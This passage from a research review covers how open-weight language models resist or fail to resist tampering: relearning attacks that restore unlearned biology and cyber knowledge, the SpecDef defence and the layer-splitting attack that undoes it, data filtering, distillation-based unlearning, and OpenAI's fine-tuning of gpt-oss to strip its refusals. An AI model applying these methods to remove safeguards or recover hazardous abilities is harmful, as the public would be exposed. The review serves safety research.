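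The same attack on a version of Zephyr trained to refuse questions on these topics raised its score from 27.9% to 57.0%, counting the answer letter to which the model gave the highest probability. RMU was therefore somewhat easier to reverse than refusal training, although unlearning is supposed to be the deeper of the two. NPO resisted the attack better, with the score recovering only to 52.7%, but it lowered the model's general knowledge more than RMU did. With 1,000 samples, the knowledge came back fully in all three cases.

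Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, ran their WMDP experiments on Zephyr-7B-beta and the base version of Llama 3 8B. They chose the base version because common unlearning methods had failed to remove the knowledge from the Instruct version, possibly because the forget set consists of academic papers and the Instruct model is trained to answer questions. Their attack used short general texts based on public articles, after checking the texts for answers to the test questions. The models then wrote free-form answers to 70 questions, which GPT-4 rated from 1 to 10. In one case the average rose from 1.27 after unlearning to 6.2 after the attack.

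In a smaller, clearer experiment, Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark", and then made it unlearn the lists. When they fine-tuned it on parts of the lists that stopped at "Anthony", the model began to write "Mark" after "Anthony" again, although the new text never contained that pair. The association had survived unlearning, but only where the original training had made it strong. If the pair had appeared seven times in each original list, the longest retraining brought it back in every test, but if it had appeared only once, it never came back.

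How much knowledge seems to return also depends on the test. Hu and colleagues could easily restore multiple-choice accuracy in a model treated with RMU, but they could not get it to finish sentences about the unlearned subject.

They also found that further training on text restores more of the forgotten material when the text is closely related to it. In a later study, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) made Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn facts about 200 famous people using gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set. They then measured how much of the original model's answers reappeared in the new ones. The overlap was 18% after unlearning, 29% after further training on texts about films and celebrities, and 27% after training on texts about car brands. Training on meaningless filler text lowered it to 16%. The text had to be meaningful, but its subject hardly mattered in this case.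 On biology questions with Zephyr, by contrast, closely related text worked much better than general college biology. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that the subject has only a limited effect and that similar sentence structure matters more.

### Removal does not guarantee slow recovery

Even if a developer really removes the information from a model, the model is not guaranteed to be tamper-resistant. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues proved this using a model with a single weight in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026).

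The input to the model is either +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the same number as the input. The model multiplies the input by its weight, *a*. With *a* = 1 it is always right. The developer releases it with *a* = 0, so its output is always zero and reveals nothing about the correct answer. The mutual information between the output and the answer is exactly zero. An attacker now fine-tunes the model on any correct example. The loss is

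$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a - 1)^2$$

and its gradient at *a* = 0 is −1. One step of size 1 moves the weight to *a* = 1, where the loss is zero and every answer is correct. Removal was complete, and recovery took a single step.

Recovery is so fast because the input already contains everything the model needs, and training only has to connect it to the output. Similarly, for many tasks, a large language model that has lost the ability still has the vocabulary, concepts and reasoning needed to rebuild it.

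A slightly larger example shows that the amount of information a model reveals can't predict the speed of recovery. Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, and outputs *abX*, where *X* is the input. The output is always zero, and so reveals nothing about *X*, both when *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 and when both weights are zero. One step of training solves the task in the first case, but ordinary training never moves the weights in the second because the gradient is zero. The second model still isn't secure, since an attacker could change a weight by hand and then continue training.

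These examples don't contradict Deeb and Roger, whose definition concerns facts that nobody can guess. A model that has truly lost the founding year of the WHO can't supply it until someone tells it the year, and an attacker who knows the year doesn't need the model. Rosati and colleagues also use a different measure of information. They compare the answer with the model's output, or the weights with the data left out of training, while Deeb and Roger compare the weights with the answer. Rosati and colleagues' result matters most for skills and general rules, where a model can learn the rest from a few examples. Deeb and Roger's test can't cover those cases.

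Rosati and colleagues found the same pattern in small experiments, none of them on Llama 3. They made BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, unlearn the difference between two categories of news article, which it then took 252 steps on average to relearn. A pretrained copy that had never trained on the news articles learned the difference in about 75 steps, while a model with random weights needed more than 1,000. General pretraining was therefore enough for fast learning, so a low step count does not by itself show that the knowledge was hidden rather than removed. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the copy without news training was also much worse at the categories that the unlearned model was meant to keep.

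In another experiment, the researchers rewrote the weights of one unlearned BERT-Tiny model without changing its outputs. The rewritten model recovered in 25 steps instead of 280, a difference that no measurement of the outputs could have predicted.

A guarantee of slow recovery would therefore need more than the removal of information. It would have to limit how much progress an attacker can make at every point in every permitted attack, since a model that is hard to train at release may become easier to train after a few updates. It would also have to define which attacks it covers, how large their updates can be, and whether the attacker may rewrite the weights before starting. Rosati and colleagues still consider removal useful because it can slow particular attacks.

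## Why suppressed knowledge returns and how far fine-tuning can be slowed

When Deeb and Roger retrained an unlearned model on some historical dates, it also recovered dates that were not in the retraining text. Unlearning must have damaged something that all the dates depended on, and retraining repaired it. Since 2025, several researchers have tried to identify this shared part and design unlearning methods that leave it unchanged. Rosati and colleagues instead studied what makes fine-tuning of any kind fast or slow.

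### What separate facts share

In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) calculated the weight changes that would make a 1-billion-parameter Llama model less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". They compared these with the changes that would make it forget that Madrid is the capital of Spain. The two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of 84%, so unlearning the French fact would also badly damage the Spanish one. Most of the change affects things that both sentences use, such as the concept of a capital. The overlap with facts of a different kind, such as which element a substance contains, was only about 10%.

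This would explain why relearning is so easy. An attacker can repair the concept of a capital with any text about capitals, even one that doesn't mention France. Similarly, ordinary biology papers could repair the general biological concepts that a model needs to answer hazardous questions.

If so, forgetting that causes no collateral damage should last. Sondej and Yang tested this with 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same attack. Forgetting survived the attack if it happened before the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%, while later forgetting was usually reversible. They found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, as the highest value at which the pattern held, so it may not apply to other models or attacks.

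### Dominant and minor components

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) described the shared part more precisely in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which Llama-3.1-8B's representations of forget-set text vary most. A few directions, the dominant components, account for most of the variation, and the many others are minor components. Xiao and colleagues argue that unlearning separates forget-set text from other text mainly along the dominant components, where relearning easily reverses the change.

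Suppose representations had only two entries. The first shows how far a text is about viruses and has a variance of 100, and the second distinguishes one fact about viruses from another and has a variance of 1. The first entry is then the dominant component and the second is the minor one. Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate formula for how much of a change along component *k* an attack reverses in *T* steps:

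$$\text{fraction reversed} \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component, and *c* depends on how the attacker trains. If *cT* is 0.03, the attack reverses 1 − e⁻³, or 95%, of a change to the first entry, but only 1 − e⁻⁰·⁰³, or 3%, of a change to the second.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the representations before calculating the unlearning loss. Training can then lower the loss only by changing the minor ones. Xiao and colleagues applied it to RMU and to MLP Breaking, a loss that Sondej and Yang had proposed. MLP Breaking acts on the output of a layer's MLP, the part of the layer where many researchers believe models store most facts. For an original output $h_0$ and a new output *h*, the loss is

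$$\text{ReLU}\left(\frac{h \cdot h_0}{\lVert h_0\rVert^2}\right)$$

It starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the two vectors are at right angles. The table shows what happens to a fact whose original representation is (10, 1).

| After unlearning | Ordinary loss | Loss with MCU | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1), unchanged | 1 | 1 | (10, 1) |
| (0, 1), first entry removed | 0.01 | 1 | (9.5, 1) |
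| (10, 0), second entry removed | 0.99 | 0 | (10, 0.03) |

Removing the first entry brings the ordinary loss close to its minimum, but the attack then restores nearly the whole representation. With MCU, removing the first entry does not reduce the loss, so training has to remove the second entry, which the attack barely restores.

The formula implies that an attacker could still restore the second entry with 100 times as many steps. Xiao and colleagues argue that this would fail in practice because different training examples pull minor components in different directions, so the effects cancel out. Both arguments are approximate because they treat the model as linear near its starting weights.

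In Llama-3.1-8B models trained with several unlearning losses, relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along the dominant components of the representations, but much less along the minor ones. Unlearning is concentrated in the dominant components partly because changes are naturally larger where representations vary more.

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) compared where unlearning and attacks change the weights. It measured how much of each change fell within the top 50 components of forget-set text in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The share was 34% for a simulated attack and between 33% and 41% for four existing unlearning methods. The same 50 components accounted for 36% of the variation in the retain set, which helps explain why unlearning also damages harmless knowledge. When the researchers translated the components into words, the top ones corresponded to broad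 terms such as "virus" and "outbreaks" and to common English words, while the lower ones responded to narrow technical details.

### Results under relearning

Sondej and Yang had already built a method on a similar idea, called Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR). In each layer, training changes a weight matrix in proportion to the layer's input *a* and the gradient *g* at its output:

$$\Delta W \propto g\,a^\top$$

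For another input *a′*, this change alters the output in proportion to $a \cdot a'$. If the fact to forget has the input (10, 1) and a harmless fact has (10, 0), the products are 101 and 100, so unlearning damages both almost equally. CIR removes the most common directions from *a* and *g* before calculating the change. In this example, *a* becomes (0, 1) and the products become 1 and 0, so the change no longer affects the harmless fact.

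Xiao and colleagues tested MCU alone and together with CIR. They used Deeb and Roger's test, retraining the model on four-fifths of the facts and measuring recovery on the rest. The WMDP attacks made 100 passes through the training facts, and they reported the highest smoothed score during each attack. The table shows the results for MLP Breaking on Llama-3.1-8B, which originally scored 64.0% on the biology questions and 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a model so that small changes to its weights do not undo the unlearning.

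| Method | Biology, before → after attack | Recovered share | Cybersecurity, before → after attack | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% → 58.8% | 87% | 27.3% → 55.8% | 94% |
| with MCU | 29.1% → 57.5% | 83% | 26.0% → 52.0% | 83% |
| with CIR | 22.1% → 29.7% | 12% | 20.2% → 37.2% | 37% |
| with CIR and MCU | 22.8% → 26.4% | 4% | 25.9% → 31.6% | 20% |
| with CIR and SAM | 25.9% → 31.4% | 16% | 26.2% → 28.5% | 11% |

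CIR made by far the largest difference. MCU alone helped little, and on cybersecurity SAM was a better addition to CIR than MCU. CIR also protected general knowledge. MMLU stayed within a point of the original 65.1% with CIR but fell by three to six points without it. CIR helped RMU much less, lowering the biology score after the attack only from 49.8% to 47.6%. Adding MCU as well lowered that score to 39.5%.

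The test sets were small. The biology set had about 29 questions, one-fifth of 144, so the 3.3-point difference between CIR with and without MCU amounts to less than one question. The benefit is more believable because it also appeared in cybersecurity, on a set of historical dates, and in two other models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B. Xiao and colleagues also tried removing an equal number of middle-ranked or random components instead of the top ones. After attack, those versions scored about 37% on cybersecurity, compared with 31.6% for MCU. This is the best evidence that the dominant components matter, because the versions differ only in which directions they remove.

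The scores are also the average probability that the model gives to the correct option, rather than ordinary accuracy. A model that gives 40% to the right letter and 20% to each of the others on every question scores 40%, but an attacker who always takes its most likely answer would be right every time. Scores close to 25% are reassuring, but a model that scores in the thirties could have more usable knowledge than its score indicates.

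Xiao and colleagues also designed an attack specifically for these methods. It fine-tunes the unlearned model to copy the original model's internal activations. With CIR and MCU together, the biology score reached only 28.0%. The experiment is a useful stress test because it gives the attacker far more information than usual, though anyone who had the original model would not need to attack the unlearned one.

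These experiments also test CIR independently, and they support much of what its developers claimed. Sondej and Yang reported that CIR reduced the biology score after an attack 80 times as much as the best rival method did, but the ratio is that large mainly because the rival barely reduced the score. By Xiao and colleagues' measurements, this model starts about 39 points above guessing, so CIR could reduce the score by at most about 39 points, and the rival by at most about half a point. The recovered shares in the table give a better idea of CIR's strength.

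### A simpler successor

RepSelect simplifies CIR. It makes one pass through the forget set and adds up the weight changes that unlearning would make. It then finds the 512 strongest directions in the total and shrinks each in proportion to its strength, so a direction ten times as strong as the weakest of the 512 keeps a tenth of its size. Before this pass, the developer briefly trains the model on the forget set with LoRA to bring out the unwanted behaviour, and discards the LoRA matrices afterwards.

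Sondej and colleagues measured the average per-token probability that Llama-3.1-8B assigned to the correct answers to 95 biology questions. RepSelect lowered it from 0.160 to 0.017, and fine-tuning on other biology facts raised it only to 0.033. Because these figures are per token, the difference grows with the length of the answer. Even after that fine-tuning, a five-token answer would be roughly 2,700 times less likely than in the original model.

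Another test used an attacker who knew how RepSelect worked and concentrated every update on the directions it had changed. This attack did worse, reaching only 0.023. The theory offers a plausible explanation. If minor components hold details specific to each fact, training on some facts can't supply the details of others, wherever the attacker directs the updates.

Sondej and colleagues report that RepSelect's reduction in answer probabilities after an attack was 4 to 40 times as large as that of the best of five other methods. They compared the methods under a strict limit on damage to ordinary text, and most of the others barely unlearned anything under that limit. In one comparison, RMU lowered the probability of biology answers only from 0.160 to 0.159 before any attack. The large ratios therefore show mainly that RepSelect can remove facts with very little side effect. RepSelect was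 much weaker at removing tendencies than facts. After fine-tuning, the protected Llama model gave harmful answers about animal abuse a probability of 0.178, higher than the original model's 0.156 before fine-tuning.

All three methods have so far erased only short lists of facts. The forget sets for WMDP restated the test questions in simple sentences, so the developers knew which facts the attacker would try to recover. Sondej and Yang estimate that protecting biology and cybersecurity as a whole would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts. Experts would have to write them down, and publishing the collection would be dangerous.

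There is still little independent testing. Casper and colleagues noted that no benchmark had yet thoroughly compared all the main types of method, including the type CIR belongs to. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. A modest relearning attack raised the average WMDP score by 27 points for RMU and 30 for Adaptive RMU, both older methods. Some other versions recovered little knowledge, but only because their general behaviour had already collapsed.

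### Curvature and the size of a step

Rosati and colleagues used the mathematics of training to study tamper resistance. An update to the weights can overshoot if it is too large, which probably happened in some of the failed attacks on TAR. How large an update can be before it overshoots depends on curvature, which is how quickly the gradient (the slope of the loss) changes as the weights move. The smoothness constant *L* is an upper limit on curvature, so moving the weights by a small distance *d* changes the gradient by at most *Ld*.

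In the single-weight example that illustrated those failures, *L* is the steepness *k*, and training converges only if the step size is below 2/*L*. The standard choice is 1/*L*. If *L* rises a hundredfold, both fall by the same factor.

The number of steps need not rise as much, because better training methods build up speed. For a bowl-shaped loss, the best possible method that uses only gradients comes with this guarantee:

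$$\text{steps} \geq \sqrt{\frac{2LD^2}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

*D* is the distance from the starting weights to the solution, and ε is how far above its minimum the loss may remain. With *D* = 1 and ε = 0.02, the guarantee is 9 steps when *L* is 1 and 99 when *L* is 100. A hundredfold increase in curvature therefore makes the attack about ten times as long. For ordinary gradient descent on a loss of any shape, the bound grows with *L*², so it increases 10,000-fold in this example. Both bounds describe the hardest cases for a given *L*, so an attack on a particular model may be quicker.

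In principle, a developer could also slow training by placing the model in a poor local minimum, a dip in the loss where training gets stuck, or by moving the weights far from any harmful solution. Rosati and colleagues think neither would work, which leaves changing the curvature of the loss. Poor local minima are rare in large networks and hard to find, and the randomness in training can get a model out of them. Pretrained models are also close to good solutions for most tasks.

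### SpecDef

Spectral Deformation, or SpecDef, raises the curvature of the loss without changing what the model writes. It works through the singular values of a weight matrix, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches its input in different directions. Rosati and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, increasing a matrix's largest singular value raises a lower limit on the curvature.

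The idea works even in a model with two weights, *a* and *b*, that multiplies its input by both. An input of 1 gives an output of 1 whether both weights are 1 or *a* is 100 and *b* is 0.01. Suppose an attacker wants an output of 1.1 and uses a step size of 0.1. If both weights start at 1, one step moves them to 1.01 and the output to about 1.02, which is closer to 1.1. If *a* starts at 100 and *b* at 0.01, the gradient for *b* is 100 times as large, so one step moves *b* to 1.01 and the output to 101.

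SpecDef does this to whole matrices:

1. The developer chooses a few layers, for example at random.
2. In each, the developer splits a weight matrix into $U\Sigma V^\top$, where Σ contains the singular values and the other two matrices only rotate or reflect vectors.
3. The developer multiplies the largest singular values by a factor α, which turns Σ into $\tilde\Sigma$.
4. The developer inserts a new layer that reverses the extra stretching.

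The two matrices together have the same effect as the original one:

$$\big(U\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^\top\big)\big(U\tilde\Sigma V^\top\big) = U\Sigma V^\top$$

The developer raises α until any update small enough to be stable is too small to have a useful effect at the computer's numerical precision. The whole procedure takes under 15 seconds for ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

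In the main experiments, Rosati and colleagues inflated the top 25 singular values in each of five layers. Scores on four general tests changed by no more than a point, even with a multiplier of a billion. They then applied SpecDef to a Llama 8B model from which ELM had removed hazardous biology. Without SpecDef, most relearning attacks raised the model's score on the biology questions above 60% within about 30 steps. With a multiplier of 10,000, every attack at least doubled the model's perplexity, usually within ten steps, and the biology score ended near or below chance. Rosati and colleagues count this as a success because the attacker ends up with a broken model.

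In practice, SpecDef tends to make an attack fail rather than take longer. A multiplier that is too small can even help the attacker, because steeper losses also produce larger gradients. In tests that trained a Llama model to give harmful answers, a multiplier of 1,000 shortened the gentlest attack from 293 steps to 33, and the final harmfulness score averaged 67%. It took a multiplier of a million for every run of this attack to break the model.

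The results were similar for GPT-OSS-20B with LoRA, where a multiplier of 10,000 made every run collapse. Rosati and colleagues also tried three training algorithms that adjust their updates to the curvature. With Muon, the most effective of these, some runs avoided collapse at a multiplier of 10,000, but every run collapsed at 100,000.

### What an informed attacker can undo

SpecDef works only against attackers who don't know about it or don't understand it. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that someone who recognised the inserted layers could merge them with the neighbouring layers. They also prove a more general limit, so hiding the inserted layers better would not solve the problem.

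The defence depends on one matrix stretching its input by an extreme factor, but an attacker can spread that stretching over several matrices without changing the model's output. If *M* is the largest singular value in a model with *n* weight matrices, the attacker can reduce it to $M^{1/k}$ by adding at most (*k* − 1)*n* layers. A factor of a million becomes two factors of a thousand, which training can handle much more easily. A factor of a billion becomes three, so each thousandfold increase by the defender requires only one more layer per matrix from the attacker.

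In an experiment with one defended layer, one added layer was enough to restore training at a multiplier of 100,000, two at 1 million and three at 1 billion. When every layer of a model with 360 million parameters was defended, the attacker had to make the model about 4, 6 and 10 times as large to overcome multipliers of 100,000, 1 million and 10 million. At 10 million, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the average time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

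A second theorem shows that, under standard assumptions about the network and its data, a developer can raise the curvature without bound only by changing the weight matrices. Any other defence that relies on raising curvature this way therefore has the same weakness. Unlearning along minor components uses curvature differently. Xiao and colleagues interpret CIR as making its changes where the relearning loss is nearly flat, so that ordinary fine-tuning reverses them slowly. The limit on raising curvature does not determine how long those changes would last.

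Rosati and colleagues conclude that controlling the speed of training can provide safety against accidental loss but not security against deliberate attackers. Qi and colleagues also distinguish between these two problems. Higher training costs may deter an amateur but would not stop a government that wanted a weapon. For security, Rosati and colleagues suggest looking at methods from outside machine learning, such as encryption and hardware that verifies what it is running.

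Even as protection against accidents, SpecDef has a serious drawback, because it blocks harmless training as well as harmful training. A hospital that fine-tuned the model on its own records would not accidentally remove the safeguards, but it would not get a working model either. Rosati and colleagues hope that later versions can block only certain kinds of data. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) suggests that a model can resist relearning and still be trainable. Its method adds a training stage after unlearning. On Llama-3.2-3B unlearned with RMU, this stage reduced the recovery of WMDP knowledge and helped the model learn to classify news articles.

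## Filtering data, retraining and testing before release

Researchers who tried to protect Llama 3 started with Meta's finished weights, which already contained the hazardous knowledge. A developer that trains its own model can keep hazardous text out of the training data, or train a new network that never acquires the unwanted abilities. It can also attack the model before release to decide whether it is safe enough to publish.

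### Filtering hazardous text from pretraining

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models from scratch on data filtered to remove text about hazardous biology. Because pretraining datasets contain hundreds of millions of documents, the first stage of their filter used little computation. They used Llama 3.3 70B to compile a list of key terms from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP biology forget set, then searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. The rest could go to a small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples to tell hazardous material from ordinary biology and general text. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the language model.

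The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens; Llama 3 trained on about 27 times as many. The researchers compared two filters. The stronger one deleted every document that the word search flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in a shorter final phase. The weaker one used the classifier in the final phase, which reduced the deletions there to 5.0%. Both filters deleted many harmless documents because the researchers preferred losing good text to letting hazardous text through.

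O'Brien and colleagues also found a weakness in the WMDP biology test: always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. They made two stricter versions. One kept only the 868 questions that other models could not answer from the options alone. The other had 1,076 questions and hid the options, comparing the probabilities the model assigned to each answer instead. With the options hidden, the filtered models scored no better than chance. On the 868-question version, they showed much less of this knowledge than an unfiltered model, though Representation Rerouting suppressed it slightly more.

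The researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid Representation Rerouting but did not raise the filtered models' biology scores at all, as one would expect if they had never learned the material. The researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities, which they measured with the MMLU subjects outside biology and tests of common sense and reading. TAR, by comparison, lowered Llama 3's MMLU score by an average of 10.6 points.

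However, these models were weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered version passed 50% on the ordinary WMDP biology test, on which Llama 3 8B scores about 70%, and they did not train the models to hold conversations. A more capable model might infer more of the missing material from the remaining data.

### A faster attack on the filtered model

Rosati and colleagues included the strongly filtered model when they counted the steps needed to pass 60% on WMDP biology. They attacked it only with the two largest update sizes, because smaller updates barely train even the unfiltered version.

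| Model | Score before attack | Steps to pass 60%, largest updates | Steps to pass 60%, second largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no unlearning | 48.2% | 10 | 20 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 20 | 23 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered model | 40.8% | 126 | Not reached in 510 |

The filtered model lasted longest, but its 126 steps are far fewer than 10,000. The difference probably comes from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on scientific papers, while Rosati and colleagues used other questions from the same test. Rosati and colleagues also set a target of 60%, well above the roughly 50% that the unfiltered version of the model had reached after training on all the hazardous text. A model that passes 60% after 126 steps of training on questions has probably learned something about how the questions are written, such as the tendency of right answers to be long. Feng and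 colleagues observed the same kind of gain on questions about fictitious authors. The row is therefore poor evidence of how fast hazardous knowledge returns, but it does show that the 10,000-step figure depends on the attacker's data and on the test.

### Facts in the prompt

A model can also use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract. When given the abstract, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Adding Representation Rerouting to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstract, so filtering and rerouting complement each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

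This matters less if the attacker can already find the right paper, because they can read it without a model. But a model that searches the web by itself might find papers its user would not. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, so a model ignorant of biology may also be worse at finding and combining sources. They know of no direct test of this on large models.

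Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of harm. O'Brien and colleagues found that models other researchers had trained on data without toxic text did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering can keep out precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but not tendencies such as rudeness or compliance, which need no special knowledge and can arise from almost any text. If so, filtering can only limit the harmful knowledge a model can provide once it stops refusing, and can't replace the refusal safeguards that failed on Llama 3.

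The researchers also tried adding false information about hazardous biology to the training data to make the true facts harder to learn. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the biology score.

### Training a new network to imitate an unlearned one

A developer who discovers a problem after pretraining would have to filter the data and start again. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, propose a cheaper way to get a similar result. Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. It makes this quantity small:

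$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x)\ \Vert\ p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is a piece of text, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The idea came from an experiment with small models of 100 million parameters. Lee and colleagues trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then used the English-only model as a teacher for two students, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both learned to produce almost exactly the teacher's outputs, so testing their answers would not have told them apart. But when the researchers fine-tuned both on Korean, the student that started from the bilingual weights learned it much faster. The other student was about as slow as the teacher, which had never seen Korean. A similar experiment with arithmetic, in which multiplication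 and division were the unwanted skills, gave the same result.

This experiment separates a model's behaviour from what its weights contain. Even after the bilingual model perfectly matched the behaviour of a model that couldn't use Korean, its weights still contained something that made Korean easy to recover. A randomly initialised network starts without this, and it can't learn the suppressed skill from a teacher whose outputs never show it.

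In practice, a developer has no teacher model that never learned the unwanted material, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model instead. They trained models to forget Korean or multiplication, using gradient difference, RMU or a method that pushes the model toward uniform predictions on the forget set, and then distilled each one into a randomly initialized network. The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers, in some cases almost as well as a model trained on filtered data. The quality of the teacher matters, as the arithmetic results show. RMU's teacher had 62% accuracy on the skills to keep and 6.8% on those to forget, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the uniform-prediction method, and RMU's student was also less resistant to relearning.

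Training a student from nothing is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried resetting the network only partly. Their method, UNDO, damages the unlearned weights before distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

*N* is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old network to discard. If a weight is 0.5, α is 0.6, β is 0.1 and the noise is 0.2, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.212. The network keeps all its weights if α is 0, and starts again from random weights if α and β are both 1. The damaged network then learns to imitate the undamaged one until it has regained 95% of its performance on the skills to keep. With more damage, the removed skills take longer to relearn, but the repair takes more compute.

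At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining needed. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. Pretraining Llama 3 8B took 1.3 million H100 GPU hours, so if the same proportions held, applying UNDO to it would take between about 780,000 and 1 million hours. Academic groups could not have done this to Llama 3, though a large company could.

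The results on hazardous knowledge are weaker. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version of UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, after unlearning the WMDP subjects. It slowed relearning under seven kinds of attack, but the model's MMLU score was 4.88% lower, and some other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and usefulness. The researchers attribute this to too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as Google used for pretraining. A company that already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one could unlearn first at little extra cost.

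### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, recently tried a form of filtering on a much more powerful model. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters, after removing material related to cyberattacks from its training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the company's results on a test of exploiting real software flaws:

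| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| V4.1-Flash, an open model from the company DeepSeek | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Filtering lowered the score by 9.5 points. Without it, the new model would have gained 57.2 points over K3, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement. The released model solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor.

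Hacking ability is probably harder to filter out than hazardous biology. A model can't easily deduce a missing fact about a virus, but if it understands programs well, it can find and exploit flaws without having read about attacks. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind the 66.4% of Claude Opus 5.5, a leading closed model. Casper and colleagues had already listed offensive and defensive cybersecurity as an area where it was unclear whether filtering could separate harmful abilities from useful ones.

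Moonshot may also have filtered too late in training to have a larger effect. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the model as built on the same base as K3, with most changes made in post-training. If so, the new model kept what K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining, and the result is little evidence for or against the approach in *Deep Ignorance*.

Whether the cuts succeeded depends on which model K3.1 Pro is compared with. Moonshot wanted to avoid extending what freely available models could do, and on this test K3.1 Pro scored below DeepSeek's model. But it scored far above K3, which is the relevant comparison for anyone worried about the total amount of help available to attackers. If K3.1 Pro's refusals resembled K3's, they would not have made up the difference. In tests by British and American government institutes published by NIST, the US standards agency, K3's safeguards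 did not stop it from trying to develop exploits.

### Fine-tuning for the worst case

A developer that can't rely on its safeguards can measure how dangerous its model would be without them. OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 120-billion-parameter version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models.

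Tests of tamper resistance look for the lowest level of safety that an attack can produce. Wallace and colleagues looked instead for the highest level of capability, and for how far it exceeded what attackers could already get:

$$\max_{\text{attack} \in A}\ \text{capability}\big(\text{attack}(\theta)\big)\ -\ \text{capability of the best model already available}$$

Under this approach, a safeguard that fails completely may be acceptable if the model has little dangerous ability to reveal, but excellent refusals may not be enough to justify a release.

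The simulated attacker had technical expertise, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not afford to build a comparable model from scratch. These resources far exceed what was needed to defeat most safeguards on Llama 3, which took only a few dozen training steps. The researchers first removed the model's refusals with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired answers. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. They then trained it on biology problems with access to a web browser and, separately, on 264 hacking exercises.

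One of the biology tests shows that testing only the released version of a model can miss abilities that appear after it is modified. The test requires written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20%. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the malicious fine-tuning it scored higher than the experts.

OpenAI mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. The two models were about equal on tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit. The extra training made little difference in hacking, and the model solved none of the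 simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even this training had not brought the model to the High level in either area, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

gpt-oss was slightly more capable in biology than other open models. Wallace and colleagues probably overstated the difference, because they did not fine-tune the rival models in the same way. They may also have understated what gpt-oss could do, because their training data was small and incomplete, and they did not try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. Their result is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

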